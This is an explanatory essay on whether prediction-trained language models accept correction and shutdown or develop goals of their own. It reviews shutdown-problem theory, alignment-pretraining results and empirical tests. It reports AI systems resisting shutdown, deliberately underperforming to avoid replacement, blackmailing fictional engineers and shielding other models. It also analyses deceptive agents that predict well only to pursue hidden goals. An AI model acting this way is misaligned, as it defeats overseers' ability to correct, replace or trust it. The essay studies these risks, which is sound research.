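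Larger models were not consistently better or worse on this measure. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases, but on hard questions bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

These models, too, were post-trained. Hägele and colleagues also tested prediction alone by training small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch. An ordinary optimisation program started from random points on a bowl-shaped function and moved towards the lowest point in steps of fixed length. The researchers wrote out its positions and steps as strings of digits and trained the networks to predict each step. Each network then continued from its own predictions, so an early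 mistake would affect every later step.

Error-incoherence grew as the networks took more steps, and the larger networks ended with more of it. A single optimiser with a single goal produced all the data, so disagreement between writers cannot be the cause. A perfect predictor would have copied the optimiser's steps exactly. The networks made small errors that accumulated along the path, as errors can when a model acts on its own earlier output. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the optimiser's goal faster than they learned to follow a long sequence of steps reliably. The larger networks came closer to the lowest point overall, even though a larger share of their remaining error varied from one run to the next.

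## Does a text predictor accept correction and shutdown?

Corrigibility is the third kind of behaviour that janus said developers could specify with data but not with a utility function. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible system to accept correction and shutdown and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. The system should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

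### Why a maximiser resists

Suppose a program's utility is the number of parcels it sorts. It has 100 parcels to sort, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. If it does nothing to prevent this, it will sort 80 on average. If it can rule out the shutdown by using the time it needs to sort five parcels, it will sort 95, so it does that. It would do the same if preventing the shutdown meant sorting up to 19 fewer parcels. It avoids shutdown only because it sorts no parcels while it is off.

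Soares and colleagues expect the same from almost any utility function, and the reasoning also applies to changes of goal. If the operators want the program to sort letters instead, the program will judge that plan by how many parcels result.

An obvious remedy is to give the program some utility, c, for shutting down when the operators press a button. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2c, while preventing the shutdown at a cost of k parcels is worth 100 − k. Prevention pays when

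k < 20 − 0.2c.

With c at 50, the program will still give up almost 10 parcels to stay on. With c at 100, it never gains by preventing shutdown. With c at 150, it does better when off, so it gains by getting the operators to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures, and they warn that a program that gains from being off might do harm on purpose to make people switch it off.

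They set out five conditions that the utility function of a corrigible agent should meet:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all five.

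Elliott Thornley later proved that the problem extends beyond expected utility maximisers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, which include transitive preferences and planning by backward reasoning, but not completeness. An agent that satisfies them will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed.

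Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when asked. An artificial agent that cared about people's wishes could likewise carry on until somebody told it to stop, and it would also treat the request as evidence that carrying on was dangerous. This is a fair point about agents that care about people's wishes, but the parcel program doesn't. An agent can also care about people in the wrong way. Soares and colleagues imagine one that aims to give people as much inner satisfaction as possible, learns that drugs do this best, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

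Another approach is to remove the preference between running and stopping, using the preferential gaps that Thornley defends. Thorstad describes a grid game in which an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button on the way. An agent that maximises coins presses the button whenever doing so yields more coins. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to play games of each length equally often, and to collect as many coins as they could in the time they had. Such an agent splits its choices evenly however many coins the longer game offers, and no utility function over coins and game lengths can reproduce this behaviour. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent much less useful, because extra time is often worth having.

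### A maximiser that accepts correction

With the right utility function, however, even a maximiser will accept correction. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed such a function for a simulated program that runs a car factory. At each step the program can build ten cars, scoring 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public will decide against petrol cars and press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The program can also build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

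Without any correction, the program lobbied to delay the press at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. It stopped lobbying if electric cars became worth exactly 2 points after the press. At 1.5 points it still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for the press to come sooner, so a designer who sets these values in advance has to get them exactly right.

Holtman's solution is to have the program calculate the balance itself. At the moment of the press, it receives a one-off payment of

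V(old rewards) − V(new rewards),

where V is the total it could expect to earn from then on. Suppose five steps remain and later points count as much as earlier ones. Petrol cars would have earned 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 points and electric cars will earn 50, so the payment is 50. The program gets 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button, and lobbying would only cost it a car. In simulations with this payment, it built petrol cars for six steps, switched to electric cars and never lobbied.

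Holtman proves that the program will follow the old rewards before the button is pressed and the new ones afterwards, provided that several assumptions hold. The program must be able to protect its own reward function, its sensors must work, the rest of the world must not react to which reward function it has, and disabling the button must have some downside for the program. In one simulation, the program would disable or press the button if doing so raised car production by 1%. In another, a character offered it six petrol cars to give up the correction payment, and it accepted. Holtman does not prove that the program will build only agents that obey shutdown commands, but expects it to have an incentive to control whatever it builds.

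As a side effect, the extra reward makes the program invest as though nobody will ever press the button. It will upgrade its petrol line just before the press, too late to use the upgrade, and it will not use any resources to protect equipment that it needs only afterwards. Holtman adds another term to the reward to correct the failure to protect equipment.

Holtman's design is a counterexample to the strong form of janus's claim, because it uses a utility function to make an agent accept correction. But the function has to refer to the button and to what the program would have earned without it, and a small error in the balance brings the lobbying back.

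### What the predictor has at stake

With a language model, we have to ask separately whether the predictor has any reason to resist shutdown and whether the character in the sampled text does.

janus gave a reason to think that the predictor has none, which is that in training the model never writes any of the text it sees. Whatever it reports after "Anna ordered the", the next passage comes from the dataset just the same. Suppose that sentences about fish are easier to continue than sentences about soup. A model that could steer the text would lower its later losses by giving fish a high probability, but in training this would only raise its loss on the current word. Training therefore never rewards the model for influencing its future input, or for influencing whether anyone stops it. The prompt also does much to determine which character the model portrays, so a user can replace a character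 with one that has the opposite goals, and the predictor has no stake in the change.

The essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* applies similar reasoning to the five conditions. It considers an ideal predictor, whose reports contain no systematic errors. Such a predictor can affect the world only through its reports. To prevent or cause a shutdown, it would have to move them away from the correct probabilities, which would not improve its score. It therefore has no incentive to shut itself down either, but the ordinary software that runs the model can stop running it.

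An ideal predictor fails the remaining two conditions. If a prompt calls for it to write a new agent, it has no incentive to make that agent obey shutdown commands. It also does not pursue its programmers' goal. The essay counts this second failure as an advantage, because programmers are likely to make mistakes when they write down a goal, and a powerful maximiser would exploit those mistakes.

This argument requires each prediction to be scored separately. An agent that maximised its total log score over its lifetime would have an incentive to be switched off, since each prediction can only lower the total or leave it unchanged, and the agent makes no predictions while off. The argument is also partly true by definition, because a network that used its reports to resist shutdown would not count as an ideal predictor. It does not show whether training produces anything close to one.

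Even an ideal predictor is corrigible only in the weak sense of not resisting. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would repair or report a broken shutdown button. Given the maintenance log of a machine with a broken button, a predictor continues the log as its writer probably would. If such writers usually overlook the fault, the most likely continuation leaves it out. If the most likely continuation of some other text is a dangerous plan, the predictor's indifference does not make the plan safe to carry out.

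### What text teaches about machines and shutdown

People in stories usually try to stay alive, and so do many fictional machines. Suppose a spaceship's computer refuses in 70% of stories where the crew orders it to switch itself off. The best prediction then gives refusal a probability of 0.7, and the refusal can have real effects if the model's output controls real equipment.

Marks and colleagues found what looks like a trace of such stories in Claude Opus 4. They began the model's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal and let the model continue. In the continuation, the goal was making paperclips, a common example in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal.

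The most direct evidence about base models comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary text. Another learned from the same text without the documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the total. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

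They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions that each offered two possible actions. The bad action would typically help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text about AI | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
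|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a very large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The evidence that ordinary text makes a model misbehave is weaker. A model that ignored the questions would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so a score of 45% or 51% shows no clear preference for it. Adding bad examples made no difference to the other questions. But removing text about AI lowered both scores, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes the character somewhat more likely to choose the bad action.

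The questions also cover deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, so they do not test shutdown alone. They test which option a model picks, and a model that could act might behave differently.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, and the differences shrank but did not disappear. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training also worked.

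### Tests of shutdown resistance

Early tests mostly recorded models' stated preferences. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models stated a preference for more resources and less oversight. The main tests of 2025 and 2026 record what models do. They use post-trained models, so they measure the character that post-training has selected and provide little evidence about base models.

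In a Palisade Research test, a model works through maths problems until a message warns that requesting the next one will shut it down. Thorstad reports that three of the thirteen models tested resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of attempts. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts under each set of instructions. The model went straight on to the shutdown 7% of the time when nobody had mentioned the possibility beforehand. This rose to 84% when the user had told it to comply, and to 100% when the user had also explained how to comply and said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The rate stayed at 100% when the message added that a newer model would replace Gemini. Attempts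 in which the model paused to look around before complying counted as non-compliance.

The researchers concluded that the model had been trying to finish its task and that the experiment gave little evidence of a survival drive. A commenter objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the theory predicts. The parcel program has no survival drive either. But a program that maximised the number of maths problems it solved would not comply just because the instruction to stop had become clearer. The model's full compliance fits a character that follows instructions and had been unsure which one mattered more.

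Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of decisions. They gave 15 models the role of an agent with tools and had each make decisions about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, give up access to computers or pass its work to a replacement. They counted as self-preservation any action that prevented, delayed or reversed the outcome the human needed. Models did this in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those episodes, the needed outcome did not happen.

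Some of their results suggest that the agents were protecting themselves. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers to a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when they faced a restricted mode instead.

Other results suggest that agents resist out of concern for the task or for people. An agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut that would remove an ordinary tool (64%) at least as often as one that would remove the agent (51%). Some of what Zhang and colleagues count as resistance may be caution, because they counted it as delay when an agent handed back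 a decision that a human had left to it. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its cases.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates self-interest from ordinary judgement by having a model advise on the same upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. If the model recommends keeping the old system only when it is that system, its role has changed its advice. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better, where keeping the old one was easiest to justify.

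Models can also protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash prevented another model's shutdown after friendly interactions with it. In a separate Google DeepMind study, self-preserving sabotage almost vanished when the prompt did not stress the importance of the model's goal. But Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments on protecting other models, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such emphasis. The parcel program would protect another program only if doing so helped it sort parcels, whereas a character modelled on people in stories might do it out of loyalty.

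Anthropic also points to stories when explaining its own models' behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. Anthropic mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The company then trained its models on stories in which AI characters face similar dilemmas, refuse to blackmail anyone and explain why. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the blackmail test.

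This agrees with what Tice and colleagues found in base models, but success on one test may not carry over to others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates of self-preservation and Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest, at 61%, though many of Haiku's cases were decisions it handed back.

### Specified or only permitted

Log loss is lowest when a predictor's characters accept shutdown as often as similar characters do in the data. If the data contain many passages like the one in the prompt, and the characters in them nearly always accept, a good predictor will portray a character that nearly always accepts. The documents that Tice and colleagues added come close to specifying corrigibility in this way. Ordinary text contains both obedient and rebellious machines, so training on it allows corrigible behaviour but doesn't specify it.

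Log loss also allows the predictor itself to be indifferent to shutdown but does not require it to be. The loss gives a network no reason to resist shutdown, but two networks that make the same predictions receive the same loss, even if one of them would resist if it could do something other than predict.

Prediction has less of an advantage here than it has with random behaviour, because always shutting down on request is one definite action that a reward for outcomes can single out. The hard part is ensuring that the agent gains nothing by preventing the request. Holtman's compensating reward achieves this under its assumptions. A designer could instead penalise each kind of interference, but Soares and colleagues expect an agent to look for kinds that the penalties do not cover. Developers who rely on prediction avoid that problem because log loss does not depend on whether the request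 comes. But they need text in which the character accepts shutdown, including in situations that no writer has yet described.

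## Could training on prediction produce a system with its own goals?

Log loss scores only a network's predictions, so a network could assign exactly the right probabilities to random, inconsistent and corrigible behaviour while pursuing a goal of its own. janus set this possibility aside by assuming that training had worked as intended. How likely it is depends on which networks training tends to produce, and on whether training ever rewards a network for the effects of its predictions.

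### Predicting a writer and being one

Suppose a web page lists numbers in threes: the product of two primes, followed by the primes, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The author chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the 89. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factorising their product is practically impossible.

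Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, uses an example like this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that predicting what a writer will write can take more ability than writing it. A less exotic example is the results section of a scientific paper, which records what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well requires knowing how the experiment would turn out. Writers may also spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Mistakes, too, can be harder to predict than to make. An actress who knows a person well enough to predict his errors and act them out on stage need not be as error-prone as he is.

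Log loss therefore continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human ability, so a model trained on human text need not level off at the human level just because humans wrote the text. But as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted, we can infer little from the lowest possible loss on a task about the loss that a particular system can reach.

The ability to factorise 8,633 doesn't show that a network has goals, because a network can do arithmetic without preferring one state of the world to another. A later reviewer of the essay complained that its title is about what the models are, while its arguments are only about the task they are trained on.

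Yudkowsky also concluded that language models are not "Simulators", and another of his examples helps explain why. A hash function turns a phrase into a string of random-looking characters from which the phrase is practically impossible to recover. Suppose many web pages give a hash followed by the phrase that produced it. A program that simulated the authors would choose a phrase, compute its hash and write down both, so each hash would match its phrase.

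Log loss trains a network of limited ability not to choose a phrase privately before writing its hash. If the hash uses 16 characters equally often, predicting each with probability 1/16 gives a loss of 2.77 on the first character. If the network instead chose a phrase and gave a probability of 0.9 to the first character of that phrase's hash, its average loss would be 4.70, because the real author almost always had a different phrase in mind. Training therefore favours equal probabilities, and when a program samples from the network, the result is a random string followed by an unrelated phrase, which none of the authors would have written.

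A perfect predictor could reverse the hash, and its samples would match, so the example doesn't contradict janus's claim about the training target. But it is a reason not to assume that a real network works by simulating the process that produced the text.

### What the trained network might be

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine hypotheses about what a language model might be internally. They set aside four that they do not expect to hold for very capable models: a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of which tokens tend to follow which, an agent that pursues some stand-in for prediction (such as good grammar), and a simulator that picks one human from a repertoire. They reject the last because what people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to model much more than the writer.

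The table describes the five hypotheses that remain.

| What the network might be | How it would choose its reports |
|---|---|
| A predictive model of the world | It reports what its source of data, such as a set of websites, would probably show next |
| A general inductor | It considers every process that might have produced the text and weights each by how well it fits |
| An agent minimising its log loss | It works out what the training set probably contains and reports that |
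| An agent maximising long-run predictive accuracy | It may accept a worse prediction now to make later ones easier |
| A deceptive agent | It predicts well in training only because this helps it to pursue some other goal later |

All five could make the same predictions throughout training on fixed text, so a developer cannot tell from a low loss which one they have. Hubinger and colleagues think a pure predictor is comparatively likely, mainly because its goal is simple.

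One argument about deceptive agents assumes that training favours networks with shorter internal descriptions. A deceptive agent can have a very short goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and can work out for itself that predicting well will keep it in use. An honest system has to store the goal its developers intended. If that goal is to satisfy human preferences, it needs a long description, even in a system that already understands the world, so the deceptive agent has an advantage. But predicting the next token is about as simple as a goal can be, so training on prediction gives the deceptive agent much less of an advantage, or none.

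A predictor also needs a specification of what to predict, which complicates its comparison with a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor's source of data to a camera pointed at part of the world. "Whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" is longer than "minimise log loss", and a deceptive agent does not have to store it, since it can infer what its developers want predicted. But if the agent's goal is to make paperclips, it needs a camera of its own to keep track of them. The comparison therefore depends on which camera is simpler to describe, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers collect their data as simply as possible.

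They give two further reasons why predictive training may not produce a deceptive agent. Such an agent has to understand that it is a model in training, and this knowledge does little to improve predictions of ordinary text. It also has to care about the future, whereas training with log loss scores each prediction immediately. Neither reason is decisive. They expect a capable enough network to learn about its own situation eventually, because knowing how developers select training data helps a little with predicting it. And because people plan, a network that predicts people needs some ability to plan. Training might redirect this ability toward the network's own goals, which they consider especially likely once developers add rewards.

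*How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that larger models often recognise that they are generating text rather than reading text written by a human, because generated text drifts away from the training data. Several commenters were sceptical and asked for a reproducible demonstration. One person replied that they had seen the same thing in a large model but were not allowed to share its outputs.

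The case for a pure predictor is plausible, but it depends on comparing description lengths that nobody can yet measure inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that prediction is the easiest goal they know of to instil reliably in a model.

A system trained to predict is not necessarily only a predictor. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with people, whose brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next. People have goals, so learning from prediction does not rule out having them. But the comparison does not show that prediction produces goals, because evolution also selected brains for what their owners' actions achieved, such as finding food, and training on a fixed text has no equivalent.

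### When a prediction can pay off later

The word "myopic" causes confusion in this debate because a network can be short-sighted in one respect and not in another. It may compute information about later words to help predict the next one, and it may do some calculations early because they will help with later predictions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that ordinary training encourages both, but does not encourage a network to produce outputs for their effects on later text.

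A commenter on that essay illustrates the difference with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. In the example, one part of a network has to predict the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part then has to predict the eleventh, 89. The weaker part's task would be easy if it also had the ninth number, 34. The stronger part could pass this on by predicting 55.0000000000034, with the 34 hidden in the decimal places. Training does not reward this, because the weaker part receives the recorded 55 whatever the stronger part predicted, and the extra digits make the first prediction worse.

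If both parts rely on a shared calculation, however, training adjusts that calculation to suit both predictions. This may make the prediction of 55 slightly less accurate if it improves the prediction of 89 by more. So the network can trade accuracy on one prediction for accuracy on another, but training still does not reward it for changing what it will have to predict.

Training on prediction can reward a network for steering the text if the network's own words enter the text before a later score. Suppose there are two equally likely next words after "fish" and four after "soup". A good predictor's loss on the next word is then 0.69 nats after "fish" and 1.39 after "soup". If the network chooses which of the two words to write, a person continues the sentence, and the network is rewarded for how well it predicts the person's next word, it will do best by writing "fish" every time.

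When a network is trained on a score that comes later, it chooses a word for its effect on that score, as an agent chooses an action for its result. If a hundred steps separated the choice from the score, there would be far more room for strategies the developer had not foreseen. Grading a long episode by its outcome can therefore encourage goal-directed behaviour, even if the outcome being graded is the accuracy of a prediction.

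Influence can also arise more slowly, because text written by models ends up in the training data of later models. Suppose a chatbot has a memorable way of explaining some formula, and its users copy the explanation into articles. The explanation will then appear many times in the next model's training text, so training will reinforce whatever internal calculations produce it. Habits can spread this way even if no network has the goal of spreading them.

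*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) analyses language models that learn from data they helped to shape. It treats them as a case of *performative prediction*, in which using a predictor changes the data it must later predict. An error in one version can then affect the data used to train later versions. Each round of training still takes its data as given, so this loop does not directly reward a network for steering the data. But the argument about fixed text requires the text to be independent of the model, and the loop removes that guarantee.

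### Forecasts that make themselves true

An ideal predictor maximises its expected score over possible reports. This is harmless as long as its reports cannot change the odds.

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability that a restaurant will close within a year, and customers react to the forecast. If it publishes 0.5, the chance of closure becomes 0.5, and if it publishes 0.99, the chance becomes 0.99. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the average log loss is 0.693 nats for 0.5 and 0.056 for 0.99, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A forecaster that minimised its average loss and accounted for its influence would publish 0.99 and almost certainly put the restaurant out of business, even if it had no preference about whether the restaurant closed.

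The standard theory of scoring assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens without it. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after the forecaster has made it.

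In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, since the last term is zero there. The table compares their average log loss with that of two other forecasts, which have the lowest loss at the low and high ends of the range.

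| Forecast | Chance of a run after the forecast | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.936 | 0.252 |

A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore publish a probability of about 0.97, which makes a run very likely but still overstates the risk. The exaggeration makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, but the forecaster gains more by making the outcome easier to predict.

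Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that remains accurate after influencing the outcome) unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For events with two outcomes, a developer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a score that keeps the error as small as desired, but such scores make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can do this. A language model predicts over thousands of possible tokens, so replacing log loss with another proper score would not solve the problem.

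Whether the problem arises depends on how training works. Ordinary training adjusts the program based on how a slightly different forecast would have scored on the outcome that occurred. It doesn't account for whether a different forecast would have changed that outcome. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper publishes each new forecast and the program keeps making small corrections. A forecast that starts at 0.7 will drift up to about 0.9, while one that starts at 0.5 will drift down to about 0.1. Both end at a self-fulfilling forecast, but the starting point determines which one, and the training process never compares their scores.

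Oesterheld and colleagues think that a predictor trained this way would probably be safer than one that chose among self-fulfilling forecasts. They say a developer could lose this protection by using a common form of reinforcement learning that makes an output more likely when a high score follows it. The developer could also lose it by trying many versions of the training procedure and keeping the one with the best total score. Both methods would favour the forecast of 0.97, and with the second the developer might not notice, because each version could use ordinary training internally. They also caution that a network may pursue a different objective in new situations, even if training gave it the right incentives.

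### Looking ahead within a text

A good prediction of the next word often depends on the words after it. A member of the Anthropic team gives an example in a comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When a user asks what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" instead of "A", the model must already have predicted that the following word will start with a vowel.

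Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, tested two explanations for why a network's internal state contains information about later words. The network may compute extra information now because it will be useful later, which they call *pre-caching*. Or what it computes for the next word may also happen to be useful later, which they call "breadcrumbs". To separate the two, they trained some networks so that errors on later words could not adjust earlier calculations, which prevented those networks from learning to pre-cache.

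The first experiment used an artificial task that was hard to do without preparation. The network read a series of numbers and usually had to repeat the current one, but occasionally had to calculate a complicated function of each of the previous ten and add up the results. When this happened 1% of the time, ordinarily trained networks had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the restricted networks and 1.26 for a program that always answered zero. The ordinarily trained networks learned to calculate the function for each number as it arrived, even though about 90% of the results would never be needed.

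With real text, the restriction made little difference to networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, but it mattered more for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments, in which a similar restriction worsened performance minimally at 117 million parameters and more in larger models.

Rhymes have since become the standard test. In 2025, Anthropic examined the internal workings of a Claude model as it wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model was already representing possible rhymes at the line break, and it then wrote a line that led to "rabbit".

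Not all models work this way. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) gave the same poem to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised the rhyme when it got there. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. They also compared the base model with its post-trained version and found that post-training had refined planning that was already present, which means that prediction alone can produce some planning.

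How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models prepared mainly for the next few tokens when trained on text generated by simple grammars, but prepared much further ahead when trained to find long paths through a network of points.

How much planning researchers find depends partly on what they count as planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a stricter definition, under which an internal representation of a later word had to cause the model to write that word and also shape the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The more successful models represented a word such as "accountant" in advance, which caused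 them to write "an" before it. This ability increased with model size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between information that is present in a network and information the network uses. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", a researcher may be able to read the coming rhyme, "night", from the network's internal state, but this shows only that the information is there. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher replaces that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme and checks whether the ending changes to match. Whether a network passes this stricter test depends on its size and design.

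A network can plan a rhyme without having a goal about the world. Poets choose the words of a line so that it can end in a rhyme, so a network that predicts poetry well has to represent how the line will end. The earlier words in the sampled text are a means to the rhyme, but the aim belongs to the simulated poet. Similarly, a model can predict a chess player's moves by working out how they lead to checkmate, without having a preference about who wins.

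A network with a goal about its future inputs would shift its reported probabilities away from the correct ones whenever this made later text easier to predict or changed what went into the next training set. The rhyme experiments do not test for this, because they measure only how a planned word affects the words around it. They do make Hubinger and colleagues' concern about repurposed machinery more concrete, since some capacity for planning exists in base models and tends to grow with size. Training on fixed text encourages the use of that capacity only for prediction, but a developer who later rewards the network for results would encourage other uses.

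## Does selecting for success turn a predictor into a maximiser?

A developer can get goal-directed behaviour from a predictor without using rewards by *conditioning on success*, which means having the model predict what an agent would do if it were going to succeed. Suppose a model has learned from records of chess games that state the winner first. If a program writes "White wins" at the start of a new record and plays the moves that the model predicts for White, the program will generally play to win.

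Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built the best-known system of this kind, Decision Transformer. They turned records of video games and simulated robots into sequences with three entries for each step: the total reward the player went on to collect, the current state, and the player's action. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. To start a new game, the developer enters the total reward they want, and the program subtracts each reward from that total as it arrives.

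In one test, the training data were 10,000 series of random moves through three rooms. A player earned a reward for reaching a door in the last room, but only if it had picked up a key in the first. Random moves succeeded 3.1% of the time, and a network that imitated all the data succeeded 1.6% of the time. The Decision Transformer, given success as its target, succeeded 94.6% of the time. A network that imitated only the successful series succeeded 95.1% of the time.

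Conditioning therefore works much like throwing away the failures and imitating what is left. On a set of robot tasks where an expert would score 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, against 56.7 for imitating the best 10% of the data and 39.5 for imitating all of it. Conditioning has an advantage when data are scarce, because the network can also learn how a game works from the losing games. On a small sample of Pong games, the Decision Transformer scored 106 and imitating the best 10% scored 2.5.

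The exact effect of conditioning follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that a player takes action a and succeeds is P(success | a) · P(a). It is also P(a | success) · P(success). Setting the two equal gives

P(a | success) = P(success | a) · P(a) / P(success).

P(success) is the same for every action, so the probability of an action among successful players is proportional to P(success | a) · P(a). A maximiser of success picks the action with the highest P(success | a), whereas a conditioned predictor's output also depends on P(a), how common the action was in the records.

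### The Shutdown Game

The AI safety researcher Raymond Douglas used this formula in a 2024 essay, *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, to argue that a conditioned predictor can play well without resisting shutdown. In his Shutdown Game, a player plays an Atari game while a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a button that ends the game and sets the score to zero. The player can disconnect the button while making any other move, without penalty. A maximiser disconnects it immediately, for the same reason that the parcel program avoided being switched off.

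Suppose that 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button, and that players win half of all games in which no shutdown occurs.

| Player's choice | Share of recorded games | Chance of winning | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the button | 1% | 50% | 1.01% |
| Leaves it connected | 99% | 49.5% | 98.99% |

Conditioning on a win raises the probability of disconnecting the button from 1% to 1.01%. This prediction is correct, because 1.01% of winners disconnected the button. But disconnecting it always improves the chance of winning, so no utility function that depends only on winning would make an agent leave it connected 99% of the time.

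The predictor accepts shutdown only because it imitates the recorded players. If 60% of them had disconnected the button, the conditioned predictor would disconnect it about 60.2% of the time.

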